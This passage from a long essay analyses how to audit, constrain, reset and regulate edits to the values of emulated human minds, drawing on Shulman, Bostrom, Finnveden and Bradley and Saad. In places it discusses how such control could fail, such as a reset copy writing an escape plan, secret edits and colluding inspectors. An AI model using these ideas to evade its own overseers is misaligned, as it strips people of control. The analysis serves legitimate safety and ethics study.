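Learning makes this harder because an emulation's synapses change all the time, so Monday's signature would not match Tuesday's file even if nobody had touched it. Operators could sign the emulation's saved states and the rules that update it, but they would still have to show that those rules alone had turned Monday's state into Tuesday's. An auditor could check this by rerunning the day from Monday's saved state with the same sensations and random numbers. If the result differed from Tuesday's file, something other than the update rules had changed it.

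Auditing a day by replaying it would take as much computing as the original day, and the emulation would have to live through the day twice. Replaying one randomly chosen hour in every 100 would take less computing, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single secret edit.

Signatures stop outsiders and careless staff from making unauthorised edits. They don't show whether an authorised edit was a good idea, and they can't stop a thief from running a stolen copy on a computer that doesn't check signatures. They also don't prevent someone from changing an emulation's values by lying to her.

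These safeguards depend on secure computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that open emulation technology would be safer if operators can keep their computers secure, but may be more dangerous if they can't. Open software would let outsiders look for hidden ways to edit a mind, but attackers could look for them too. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think the computers can be secured.

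### Edits that need several approvals

A single key holder might be bribed or mistaken, so operators could divide the signing key among five holders and require any three to approve an edit together. If each holder independently had a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad edit, at least three would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time. The risk would be higher if all the holders relied on the same misleading test report. Requiring all five to approve would be safer, but if each had a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach, an urgent repair would have to wait 23 per cent of the time.

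One of the holders could be a reference copy of the emulation, started from a saved state whenever someone proposes an edit. Like any older version, the copy might mistake new knowledge for corruption.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses this problem while examining how an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. It suggests three signs that a better-informed version of a mind has drifted. Its wishes may plainly contradict values that the original had stated clearly. An accurate summary of its wishes may convince a less-informed version that the better-informed one has broken a rule that the less-informed one never wanted broken. Or the better-informed version's verdict may depend on something it agrees is irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

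Operators could use several reference copies to test whether approval of an edit depends on how it is presented. Suppose ten copies hear about the edit's benefits first, and ten hear about its risks first. If nine of the first group approve and only two of the second, the approvals reflect the briefing more than the edit. Whoever writes the briefings can strongly influence the result, so Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies advise on how to brief later copies.

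Another proposal is to take a majority vote among many similar minds to cancel out random drift. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10 per cent chance of having drifted far enough to give the wrong answer, most of them would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. A vote does not protect against an edit made to all 11 copies, because the edit may have pushed them all in the same direction. Nor does it protect against any blind spot that the original person had, since the copies may all share it.

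### Small steps and small trials

Operators could limit how far each edit may move the results of value tests. This would work better than limiting the number of changed connections, since the number of neurons removed from the simulated fly was a poor guide to the harm. The limit would rule out some large improvements and repairs. If an edit had made someone cruel, operators would have to reverse the change in small steps or restore a saved state.

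Limiting how often operators may edit gives slow effects time to appear. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, operators could wait one subjective year after each edit and still finish 40 edits in about two calendar weeks. Limiting the size of each edit would not stop a long series of approved edits, like Gandhi's pills, from adding up to a large change, so operators would also need to limit the total distance from the original.

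Many small edits might do harm even if none of them affected values. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) draws on Hanson's views on software to formulate a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Hanson argues in the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that reorganising the code only delays the decline. Nobody knows whether simulated neurons would decay in this way, but some language models lost general abilities after a few dozen edits.

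Operators could reduce the damage by keeping the original file and a list of the edits that had worked. To make a new edit, they would apply it and the whole list to a fresh copy of the original, which would then contain none of the failed edits or the attempts to correct them. But the new copy would lack everything the emulation had learned since the scan.

Operators could also try each edit on a few copies before using it widely. Suppose an edit causes an obvious value shift in one copy out of 500, depending on what the copy experiences. A trial with ten copies would have only about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a second trial with 1,000 copies would have about an 86 per cent chance. The larger trial would harm two copies on average, compared with 2,000 if the operators gave the edit to a million copies straight away.

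Finnveden and colleagues would use trials for learning as well. If many minds needed important information, a few would learn it first, and testers would check whether those minds' goals had changed. They also suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted mind that would give it a new skill.

Trials can miss harms that appear only after they end, and the copies that take part bear most of the cost.

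### Going back to a saved state

After a bad edit, operators can restore a state saved before it. This is the most dependable repair because it reverses the edit's effects on the mind even if nobody understands them. But weekly saved states of 8,000 terabytes each would fill about 416,000 terabytes a year before compression.

The operators must also know how far back to go. Suppose an emulation has 1,000 saved states and was kind at the start but now behaves cruelly. Testers could start a copy from the middle state. If that copy was kind, the change happened later, so they would next try the state halfway between the middle and the end. About ten such tests would locate an abrupt shift. If she had drifted gradually, no single state would mark the change, and somebody would have to decide how much drift was too much.

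The later she is restored, the more of her life she would lose. After a week, she would lose a week of memories, but after 20 years she would lose her friends, her skills and perhaps a marriage. She might then refuse, and her employer might agree with her. If the people who decide whether to restore her are emulations who received the same edit, it could have changed them too. At least one person with the authority to order a restoration should therefore be someone who has not received the edit.

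### Regular resets

Operators could reset an emulation regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong, as Shulman's superorganisms do when they replace working copies with fresh ones. This limits gradual drift even if nobody can measure it. It would also limit the effects of an edit that made an emulation too plastic, because no copy would run long enough to change very far.

Forgetting can be useful in itself. Shulman imagines two hostile countries enforcing a treaty with joint teams of emulated inspectors. A program with published code would protect each team from tampering, and the inspectors could send only short, public messages. Regularly returning them to a saved state would make them forget military secrets they could otherwise carry home.

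The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took the idea further in a thought experiment called "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein". In it, designers find a brilliant and highly ethical scientist, emulate her and run her at enormous speed so that she can make the world safe. They reset her to her initial state after every subjective hour. She can leave her next self any information she likes, but only as books in a virtual library.

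The scheme relies on the assumption that a thoughtful person's values rarely change in an hour. That is plausible, but if the chance that she turned against the scheme in any given hour were one in a million, it would still happen about nine times in 1,000 subjective years. One of those selves could write a persuasive book, or a plan for escaping the resets, and every later self could read it.

Each reset would also restore whatever state she was in when her designers saved her, so if she was irritable then, she would start every hour irritable. She might do worse research without colleagues, though the designers could reset a small community together. Some people regard each reset as a death, while others see it as the loss of an hour's memory. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

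This example uses invented numbers to show how much working time learning resets could take up. Suppose random events move a value by 0.1 SD in a typical year, as in the earlier drift model, and that over periods of up to a year the typical drift grows with the square root of time. Each copy first reads notes on all the work done so far, at one minute of reading per hour of work, and spends the rest of its time on new work. The table shows the results over ten subjective years.

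| Time between resets | Typical drift before a reset (SD) | Share of time left for new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.07% |
| 1 day | 0.005 | 2% |
| 1 week | 0.014 | 11% |
| 1 month | 0.029 | 43% |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 93% |
| No reset in 10 years | 0.22 | 100% |

With hourly resets, the scientist could never get beyond 60 hours of new work, because reading the notes from those 60 hours would take the whole hour. Yearly resets would more than halve the drift and reduce the work done by only 7 per cent. Going from monthly to weekly resets would halve the drift again but reduce the remaining work by almost three quarters. Very short periods between resets therefore make sense only when even slight drift would be dangerous, or when each task needs little background.

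A good index would help, since a copy could skip most of the notes. But notes can't pass on everything. Even if a surgeon described what she had learned in a year of practice, her next self would still have to practise.

The notes could also carry some drift. If deviations were random and half of each copy's deviation passed to the next copy through its notes, the typical deviation would level off only about 15 per cent higher than the table shows. The increase would be larger if the notes always pushed in one direction.

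To keep learning that won't fit into notes, Shulman would save a new state after a copy had learned what it needed, then use that state for many short tasks. Value drift would carry over from one update to the next. Suppose operators update the saved state once a year, from a copy that has spent a month learning, and nothing pulls its values back toward the originals. After 100 updates, the typical drift would be about 0.29 SD, compared with 1 SD for an emulation that had run for the whole century. Testing each new state before using it could reduce the drift, but resetting an emulation would no longer restore its original values.

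### Staying close to a living original

Another check is to compare an emulation with the person she came from, if that person is still alive. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth argues that most emulations would care at least a little about their originals, and that some could act almost perfectly on their behalf. But he expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift from the original's state of mind. She would have to keep studying the original to understand what the original wants, and even then she might not want the same things.

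Keeping up with the original would require her continued cooperation and regular information about her. Operators could learn what she says she wants from conversations, but might miss changes she had not noticed. For building an emulation, Wyeth suggests a richer source, recordings of the person's brain and body. A learning program would predict her actions from these recordings, and its trainers would gradually lengthen the gap between recording and action so that it could not just read off a decision she had already made. Similar recordings could help keep an existing emulation up to date, though operators would then be changing the emulation's values by training her to match someone else.

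Speed is another obstacle. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through nearly three years while her original lived through one day. She could spend a subjective decade on a decision before her original answered a letter about it. Pausing her between conversations would solve this but give up the advantage of running fast.

The person who was scanned would change too. If she became less generous after the scan, an emulation who kept matching her current values would also become less generous, while one who kept the values recorded in the scan would not. Operators who want to prevent drift must therefore decide whether to measure it against the person as she was when scanned or as she is now.

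### Holding values fixed for very long periods

The philosopher Will MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for a future point after which the values that control actions stop changing, according to Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make this technically possible, and much of its argument also applies to emulations.

Keeping the file intact is the easier part. Operators could store many copies, compare them regularly and set each bit (a 0 or 1) to its value in most copies. Suppose, very pessimistically, that 1 per cent of the bits in every copy go wrong at random each year. With 11 copies, a file of 8,000 terabytes would still have nearly 30 million wrong bits after one correction. With 31 copies, the chance of any wrong bits after one correction would be about one in six million, and after a million yearly corrections the file would probably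 still have none.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that better codes need far less extra storage than this. Computers can protect a running program in a similar way, by doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. Keeping the copies far apart would prevent a single fire or earthquake from damaging many at once.

An error-free file doesn't guarantee constant values. Error correction ensures that the computer follows the emulation's rules exactly, but those rules allow experience to change the emulated person. She could become crueller after a betrayal, for example, without the computer making any error.

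Keeping an emulated mind switched off would prevent its values from drifting, but then it couldn't decide anything. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes starting preserved minds only when a difficult question comes up. Writings are a poor substitute because they don't cover everything. The Bible, for example, contains too little information for us to know what its writers would have thought about later technologies. A preserved mind could hear about a new situation and give an opinion on it.

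To do so, she would first have to learn about the situation, and the longer she had been stored, the more she would have to learn. Someone stored today might have to decide in 1,000 years whether two merged minds should have one vote or two. By the time she understood the question, she might have changed her mind about what voting is for. The file would still contain exactly the person who went into storage, but it might not contain a single answer to the question, because her answer could depend on how she was briefed.

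Several copies could hear different briefings and then discuss the question, as reference copies might before an edit. If they still disagreed, an institution that feared drift could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid the subject in future. It could even halt philosophical inquiry or technological progress to reduce the number of new questions, and its values might then stay fixed because nobody examined them.

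Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate drift from within, though they admit they can't identify and exclude every source. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since that would be compatible with complete stagnation. They assume that no rival could overthrow the institution. They also expect newly designed AI to suit the purpose better than emulations, because people's values drift unnecessarily and copies of one person might fight over whose happiness came first. Editing could reduce both problems, but the editors would then be preserving values they had changed.

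These tools would work whether the values they preserve are good or bad. Shulman notes that copies of one saved state could staff an entire police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. Such a force could protect a democracy, but it could also serve a dictator, since regular resets would stop the police from tiring of the job or sympathising with the people they watched.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be designed to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would leave a way to correct bad values, but only if the voters were safe from editing too. Otherwise, whoever controlled their software could change how they voted while following every rule of the election.

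## Consent, law and enforcement

Whoever controls an emulated person's software can change what she wants, so the obvious first rule is that nobody may edit her without her permission. Permission settles a great deal in medicine because patients usually have the same priorities before and after an operation. But after an emulated person's values are edited, she may disagree with her earlier self about whether the edit was a good idea.

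### Who has to agree

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a disagreement like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her himself, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

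Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and feel that the older man can't release her from it. If so, an emulated person could consent to an edit on strict terms and hold her later self to them. She might require a return to her saved state if she ever stopped caring about her children. But the older man may also be right. He may have since learned something about land or peasants, and nothing in the story shows that the young man's ideals were correct.

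Unlike a human's earlier self, an emulation's earlier self could be consulted after an edit, because its operators could start a copy from a state saved beforehand. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests letting earlier saved states approve or veto a change after observing its effects, so they would not have to rely on a forecast.

Her authority may not last forever. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is Relation R rather than strict identity, and Shulman quotes him when discussing whether emulations would accept deletion. Relation R has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still holding an intention. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit counts connectedness as strong if at least half the links that normally hold from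 one day to the next are present.

Suppose each edit breaks 10 per cent of the remaining links. Every version is strongly connected to the next, so continuity is never broken. But after seven edits fewer than half of the links to the original remain, and after 22 fewer than a tenth do. A court that cared about continuity could treat the original's consent as binding throughout, while one that cared about connectedness would have reason to ask for fresh consent after about six edits. Parfit thought the links could have any cause and still preserve what matters. Someone who thinks they need their normal cause might say that an edit breaks a link even if the same change would have left it intact had it come through experience.

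Asking a person to approve an edit after it has been made adds little to the approval she gave beforehand. Suppose half of all proposed edits are bad. Before an edit, people approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Afterwards, they approve 99 per cent of the good ones and 95 per cent of the bad ones, because a bad edit often makes people like what they have become. If a person approves an edit beforehand, the chance that it is bad falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Also approving it afterwards lowers that chance only to 9.6 per cent, but objecting afterwards raises it to about 36 per cent. The edited person's complaints therefore deserve far more weight than her satisfaction. She should be able to demand a review, but her satisfaction should not excuse an edit that she had refused beforehand.

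Even consent given beforehand can fail to protect people when minds are easy to copy. Bostrom and Shulman worry about an unusually compliant person who copies herself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want workers like her. If one person in a million would agree to any edit, an employer of humans would have trouble staffing an office with such people, but an employer of emulations would need to find only one to copy.

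### Whether shaping values is itself mistreatment

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that adjusting a mind until it has acceptable goals would probably wrong it in several ways at once. Their example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company places her in staged situations, erases her memory when she makes a choice it dislikes, adjusts her brain's settings and tests her again. When she begins to think that humans should not dominate minds like hers, the company deletes the belief. Finally, it gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years for Emma but just under two calendar years.

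They list ten wrongs, including brainwashing, deception, surveillance, confinement, exploitation and the destruction of rejected versions. Several would be hard to remove without abandoning the procedure. For example, the company wants to know how Emma behaves when nobody is watching, so it has to watch her secretly. It also can't easily rely on her consent, because the process shapes that consent and she would have to agree before the process began. If the company is deceiving her, her consent also isn't informed.

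One reply is that developers could make a mind that wants its treatment from the start. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs to have particular motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. Bradley and Saad discuss the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's thought experiment about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data because its makers gave it that ambition. They answer that nobody could write Emma's values in advance, so her makers have to change values she already has. This answer is even stronger for an emulation of a particular person, who already has a lifetime's worth of values. Bradley and Saad also doubt that making Sun Probe would be acceptable if its mission were trivial, or if it never had a chance to reconsider its values.

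The company might instead compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure. That could make her life worth living, but it wouldn't excuse wronging her, just as a man who punches a colleague isn't excused by having once supported her pay rise. Nor would it help the versions of Emma deleted along the way. The company might also argue that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise build emulations first. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company acted on this excuse, together they would create the race that each was citing. They accept that the ethics of such races are difficult and don't claim that aligning an emulation ethically is impossible.

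Doubt about whether Emma is conscious gives the company only a limited defence. Bradley and Saad think it is unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, subjecting her to 10 million years of such treatment would on average be equivalent to subjecting a person to 100,000 years of it.

Their case is much weaker against an edit that somebody requests for her own good. They stress repeatedly that Emma's deception and suffering are not primarily for her benefit. A woman who asks her doctors to relieve a phobia, and agrees beforehand that they may stage misleading situations to check for side effects, is more like a volunteer in a psychology experiment. She can consent to being deceived without knowing the details, provided the deception has limits and somebody tells her about it afterwards.

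### Editing people who refuse

Refusals are hardest to handle when a person's values already make her dangerous. If an edit has made someone cruel, she may refuse the repair, and waiting for her consent would leave others at risk. Restoring a saved state that she had agreed to return to is easier to justify than writing new values into her, because it relies on her own earlier decision. Operators could also pause her or take away her power over other people while they looked for a remedy she would accept.

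The online essay *3. Uploading* argues that human emulations could not safely have superhuman abilities, because having human desires doesn't make someone care about other people's desires. It would forbid some abilities and allow others only under conditions such as less mental privacy, close supervision, or being modified to care more about other people. A commenter suggests going further and experimenting on an emulated human until it is safer than an artificial system would be. The commenter calls this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

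An emulated person could decline the modification and do without the extra ability, but she has no real choice if she needs that ability to earn a living. Bostrom and Shulman expect pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements and families, as well as coercion by governments and criminals. They are especially concerned about edits that produce extreme loyalty. If one faction's members prove their devotion by making themselves unable to doubt it, rival factions may demand the same of their own members, leaving nobody on any side who wants to compromise.

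### What testers owe their copies

Testing an edit before using it widely protects the people who receive it later, but it puts the copies in the trial at risk. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Sandberg as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses". *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain, by analogy with real ones. The same approach would give a human test copy at least the protection of a human volunteer, including the right to leave the trial. It gives less guidance about deleting a copy, because no human volunteer has a near-duplicate who shares all their memories from before the trial.

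Relation R suggests that deleting a copy matters more the longer she has lived apart from the others. Shulman notes that some people might think deleting a copy and replacing her with one made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Deleting a copy who had spent ten subjective years in a trial would erase ten years that nobody else remembered. An edit that changed her values would also make her less like the surviving copies. Failed copies, which testers would most want to delete, therefore have the least reason to think they would live on in another copy.

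The person who agreed to be copied can't consent to deletion on behalf of every copy. Each copy would remember agreeing to be deleted, but one might change her mind, and testing an edit to values is quite likely to produce copies who do. Self-defence is a poor excuse for deleting her anyway. Bradley and Saad observe that many of Emma's rejected versions threatened nobody, and that if a later one was dangerous, the company had made her that way.

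Storing copies would at least make it possible to revive them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the final states of the most advanced AI systems, or enough information to reconstruct them exactly, and suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on storage may be reasonable. At 8,000 terabytes each, the final states of 1,000 emulated copies would fill 8 million terabytes. Storing one starting state and a record of each copy's sensations and random numbers would take much less space, but operators would have to rerun a copy's trial to reconstruct her. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. On that view, a copy who had suffered in the trial would suffer again. The same objection applies to auditing an emulation by replaying her day.

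A stored copy also has no life until somebody restarts her, and Bradley and Saad ask what would prevent her eventual destruction. Retirement may be a better offer than storage. If computing costs are proportional to speed, running 1,000 retired copies at ordinary human speed would cost about as much as running one worker at a thousand times that speed, which a large lineage could easily afford. Regulators could require experimenters to set aside the money before a trial began, which would also discourage them from making more copies than they needed.

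### How much change to allow

A rule against any change in values would forbid the changes that come with growing up. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* offers a looser standard, in which digital minds may change in roughly the style and degree that biological humans would have. Hanson was writing about cultures, but a regulator could apply his standard to edits. In the Dutch surveys, a person's score on a value typically moved by about 0.2 SD in a year once noise was removed. If each year's movement were independent of the others, the typical movement over 40 years would be only about 1.3 SD, because changes in different directions partly cancel out. Forty edits of 0.2 SD in the same direction would add up to 8 SD. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could receive those edits a subjective year apart in about two weeks of real time. Each edit would be the size of a typical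 year's change, so the limit should apply to the total.

The word "style" could be more restrictive than "degree". Humans mostly change through experience, argument and age, which a direct edit bypasses. Read literally, this part of the standard would forbid nearly all edits to values, except perhaps those that resembled the effects of existing drugs.

The post *Value Deathism* criticizes Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for accepting that future values will differ from ours. It compares them to people who persuade themselves that death is good because they can't avoid it. The post argues that value drift, whether slow or sudden, would make the future worse by the standards people hold now, and that it isn't acceptable just because it may be impossible to stop.

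The best replies to *Value Deathism* are in its comments. One commenter wants future decisions to be made by people who have seen the future, so some change is part of what he values now. Another says his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but thinks they would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work today. A third asks whether people are worse off because puberty made them care about sex. The ancestors would have been applying their old values to new facts, whereas puberty introduces a desire that no fact would have given a child.

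This suggests allowing a larger change if an unedited copy that knew everything the edited one knows would endorse it. This test would permit the ancestors' change of mind and reject an edit whose only defence was that people liked the result. It would probably also have rejected the changes of puberty, so it can't be the only test. It might be most useful as a condition for changes beyond the ordinary human range.

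Other writers fear random drift and permanent lock-in about equally. Drift could lead people, through steps that each generation approved, to values that almost nobody alive today would recognise as human, while lock-in could preserve today's mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A regulator could turn this advice into a rule based on the kind of edit rather than its size. Such a rule might allow a large but reversible increase in patience but forbid a slight aversion to questioning one's own values, like Emma's.

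Such a rule would be awkward for people who want to bind themselves. Bostrom and Shulman count protecting ideals from temptation and making firm promises among the benefits of editing minds. The Russian's document is a possible model, since it bound him but let his wife release him. A law could similarly allow binding edits that expire after a fixed time or that an independent person can undo.

### What existing law covers

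The closest precedents concern brain surgery. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, decided by a Michigan court in 1973, involved a man whom the state had confined for about 17 years. His doctors proposed an experimental operation to reduce his aggression. The court held that someone in his position could not give valid consent, because his hope of release depended on the people who were asking. An emulated worker whose employer owns the computer she runs on would be at least as dependent. In 1977 a US national commission recommended independent review of psychosurgery rather than a ban.

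In England and Wales, section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983 requires a patient's consent to any operation that destroys brain tissue or its functioning, and nobody else can consent on the patient's behalf. Three independent people, one of them a doctor, must certify that the patient understands the treatment and has agreed to it, but only the doctor must certify that it is appropriate. A similar panel could review edits to an emulation's values, although the section itself concerns surgery on brain tissue, which an emulation does not have.

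More recent rules cover devices that read or influence the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technological development respect people's mental integrity and that the law protect brain activity and the information taken from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator, and ordered the company Emotiv to delete data it had kept from a headset he had used to record his brain's electrical activity. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought.

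None of these rules clearly covers a mind that exists only as software. They could protect a living person during scanning, and perhaps give her some control over the scan afterwards. To protect the emulation herself, a Chilean court would have to decide that she was a person and not a collection of somebody's brain data. If the court treated her as data, it might order her deletion, the remedy that protected Girardi's privacy. Gizmodo raises the possibility that the law will treat emulations as non-persons and give them no protection from destructive editing. It also quotes Sandberg's warning that even an emulation with rights might be unable to express her wishes. She would then need a guardian, and Section 57 would be a poor model because it doesn't provide for patients who can't consent.

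### Proposals for emulations

Laws written for emulations could start by regulating who is scanned. Shulman's advice to choose and test the first people carefully would reduce the temptation to edit, because employers could start with someone whose values they already trusted. But Econlib (2016) argues, in a response to Hanson's book on emulations, that self-interested creators could select docile people and treat them as slaves unless morality or law prevented it. They could do this without editing anyone, so a law that covered only editing would not cover it. *3. Uploading* also doubts that good character would be enough, since power corrupts people who had behaved well without it.

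A licensing system could regulate edits made after the scan. Routine treatments might need only the person's consent and a test report, while an edit intended to change values would also need an independent panel and a plan for the test copies. Edits that made someone permanently unwilling to reverse them would be illegal. Bostrom and Shulman propose stronger standards of consent and restrictions on certain kinds of modification, though they don't describe a licence.

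Licences have little force unless somebody can detect unlicensed edits. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to monitor any computer capable of running a mind, including private ones. They compare the task to protecting children from abuse, because an owner could imprison or torture an emulation without anyone outside knowing. To protect privacy, a digital inspector could examine everything on the machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and forget what it had seen, as Shulman's treaty inspectors would.

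Those treaty inspectors would extend the monitoring across borders. Each government would contribute copies from its own trusted lineage, and each member of a joint team would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Shulman was concerned with dangerous technology, but such a team could also look for forbidden edits.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower and its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first emulations. Gradual change would give regulators more time to respond to editing, but the effects of the first edits would be harder to predict if brains were poorly understood.

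The table compares these proposals on four ways in which rules about editing could fail.

| Proposal | Secret editing | Stolen copies | Rival jurisdictions | Abuse by the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the first people | Reduces the motive only | No protection | Others may select docile people | Selectors could favour obedience |
| Licensing edits | Weak without inspection | Thieves won't apply | Editing can move abroad | Officials could license loyalty edits |
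| Inspecting computers | Strong if nearly complete | Strong if nearly complete | Stops at the border | Gives officials access to every mind |
| Joint inspection teams | Strong among members | Strong among members | Works if serious rivals join | Members check one another but could collude |
| Earlier development | More time to notice | Depends on computer security | More time to negotiate | Little direct effect |

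Secret editing is difficult to catch in time when emulations run much faster than humans. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of computers each month and recognise an illegal laboratory nine times out of ten. A laboratory on one computer would have about a 90 per cent chance of going undetected for a year, and at a thousand times human speed the emulations imprisoned there would live through 1,000 years. To have an even chance of finding it within a month, inspectors would have to examine about 56 per cent of all computers. That month would contain 83 subjective years of abuse at a thousand times human speed, or ten subjective months at ten times human speed. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, but only while emulations needed them to run.

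Stealing a copy of an emulated mind can harm related copies as well as the one taken. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind, and that attackers could experiment on an exact copy until they found a psychological weakness to use against all the related copies. A thief could try 10,000 lies or threats on one stolen copy, restoring her after each failure, and the woman he eventually approached would not know he had rehearsed. Licensing would not deter such a thief. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think that emulation is much more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal.

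The threat of punishment may not work either. Members of a lineage who willingly die for one another have little to fear from individual sentences, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that courts may have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. For example, a court could cancel all the lineage's editing licences, but that would also penalise copies who had done nothing wrong. A lineage spread across several countries could survive losing its licences in any one of them.

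Competition would also make it hard for one country to maintain strict rules alone. Bostrom and Shulman warn that ethically concerned countries and companies should not burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and they prefer joint action. Treaties would need inspectors that both sides trusted. If two governments built an inspector together, the more skilled one might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled side design the inspector and the more skilled side check it. This fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough inspector. With human emulations, each side would also have to show that it had not secretly edited its own inspectors before the treaty began.

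A system that could stop all secret editing would also be extremely useful to a government that wanted to edit minds secretly. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes, and inspectors employed by those regimes would not object. Bostrom and Shulman would put autonomous security forces under the joint control of several groups in society. *3. Uploading* relies on an AI legal system at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation. Such a system would be effective if it were honest, but almost impossible to remove if it were corrupt.

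Regulators could reduce the rewards of abuse. *3. Uploading* proposes giving each original person one vote to share among all her copies, so a government that made a million copies of a supporter would gain no votes. It could still gain votes by editing people who already had separate ones. Inspectors could be allowed to read a mind but not change it, while the keys needed for edits stayed with people whom the government could not appoint or dismiss. Even then, whoever runs the computers could power down troublemakers or copy them less often, as a commenter on the essay notes.
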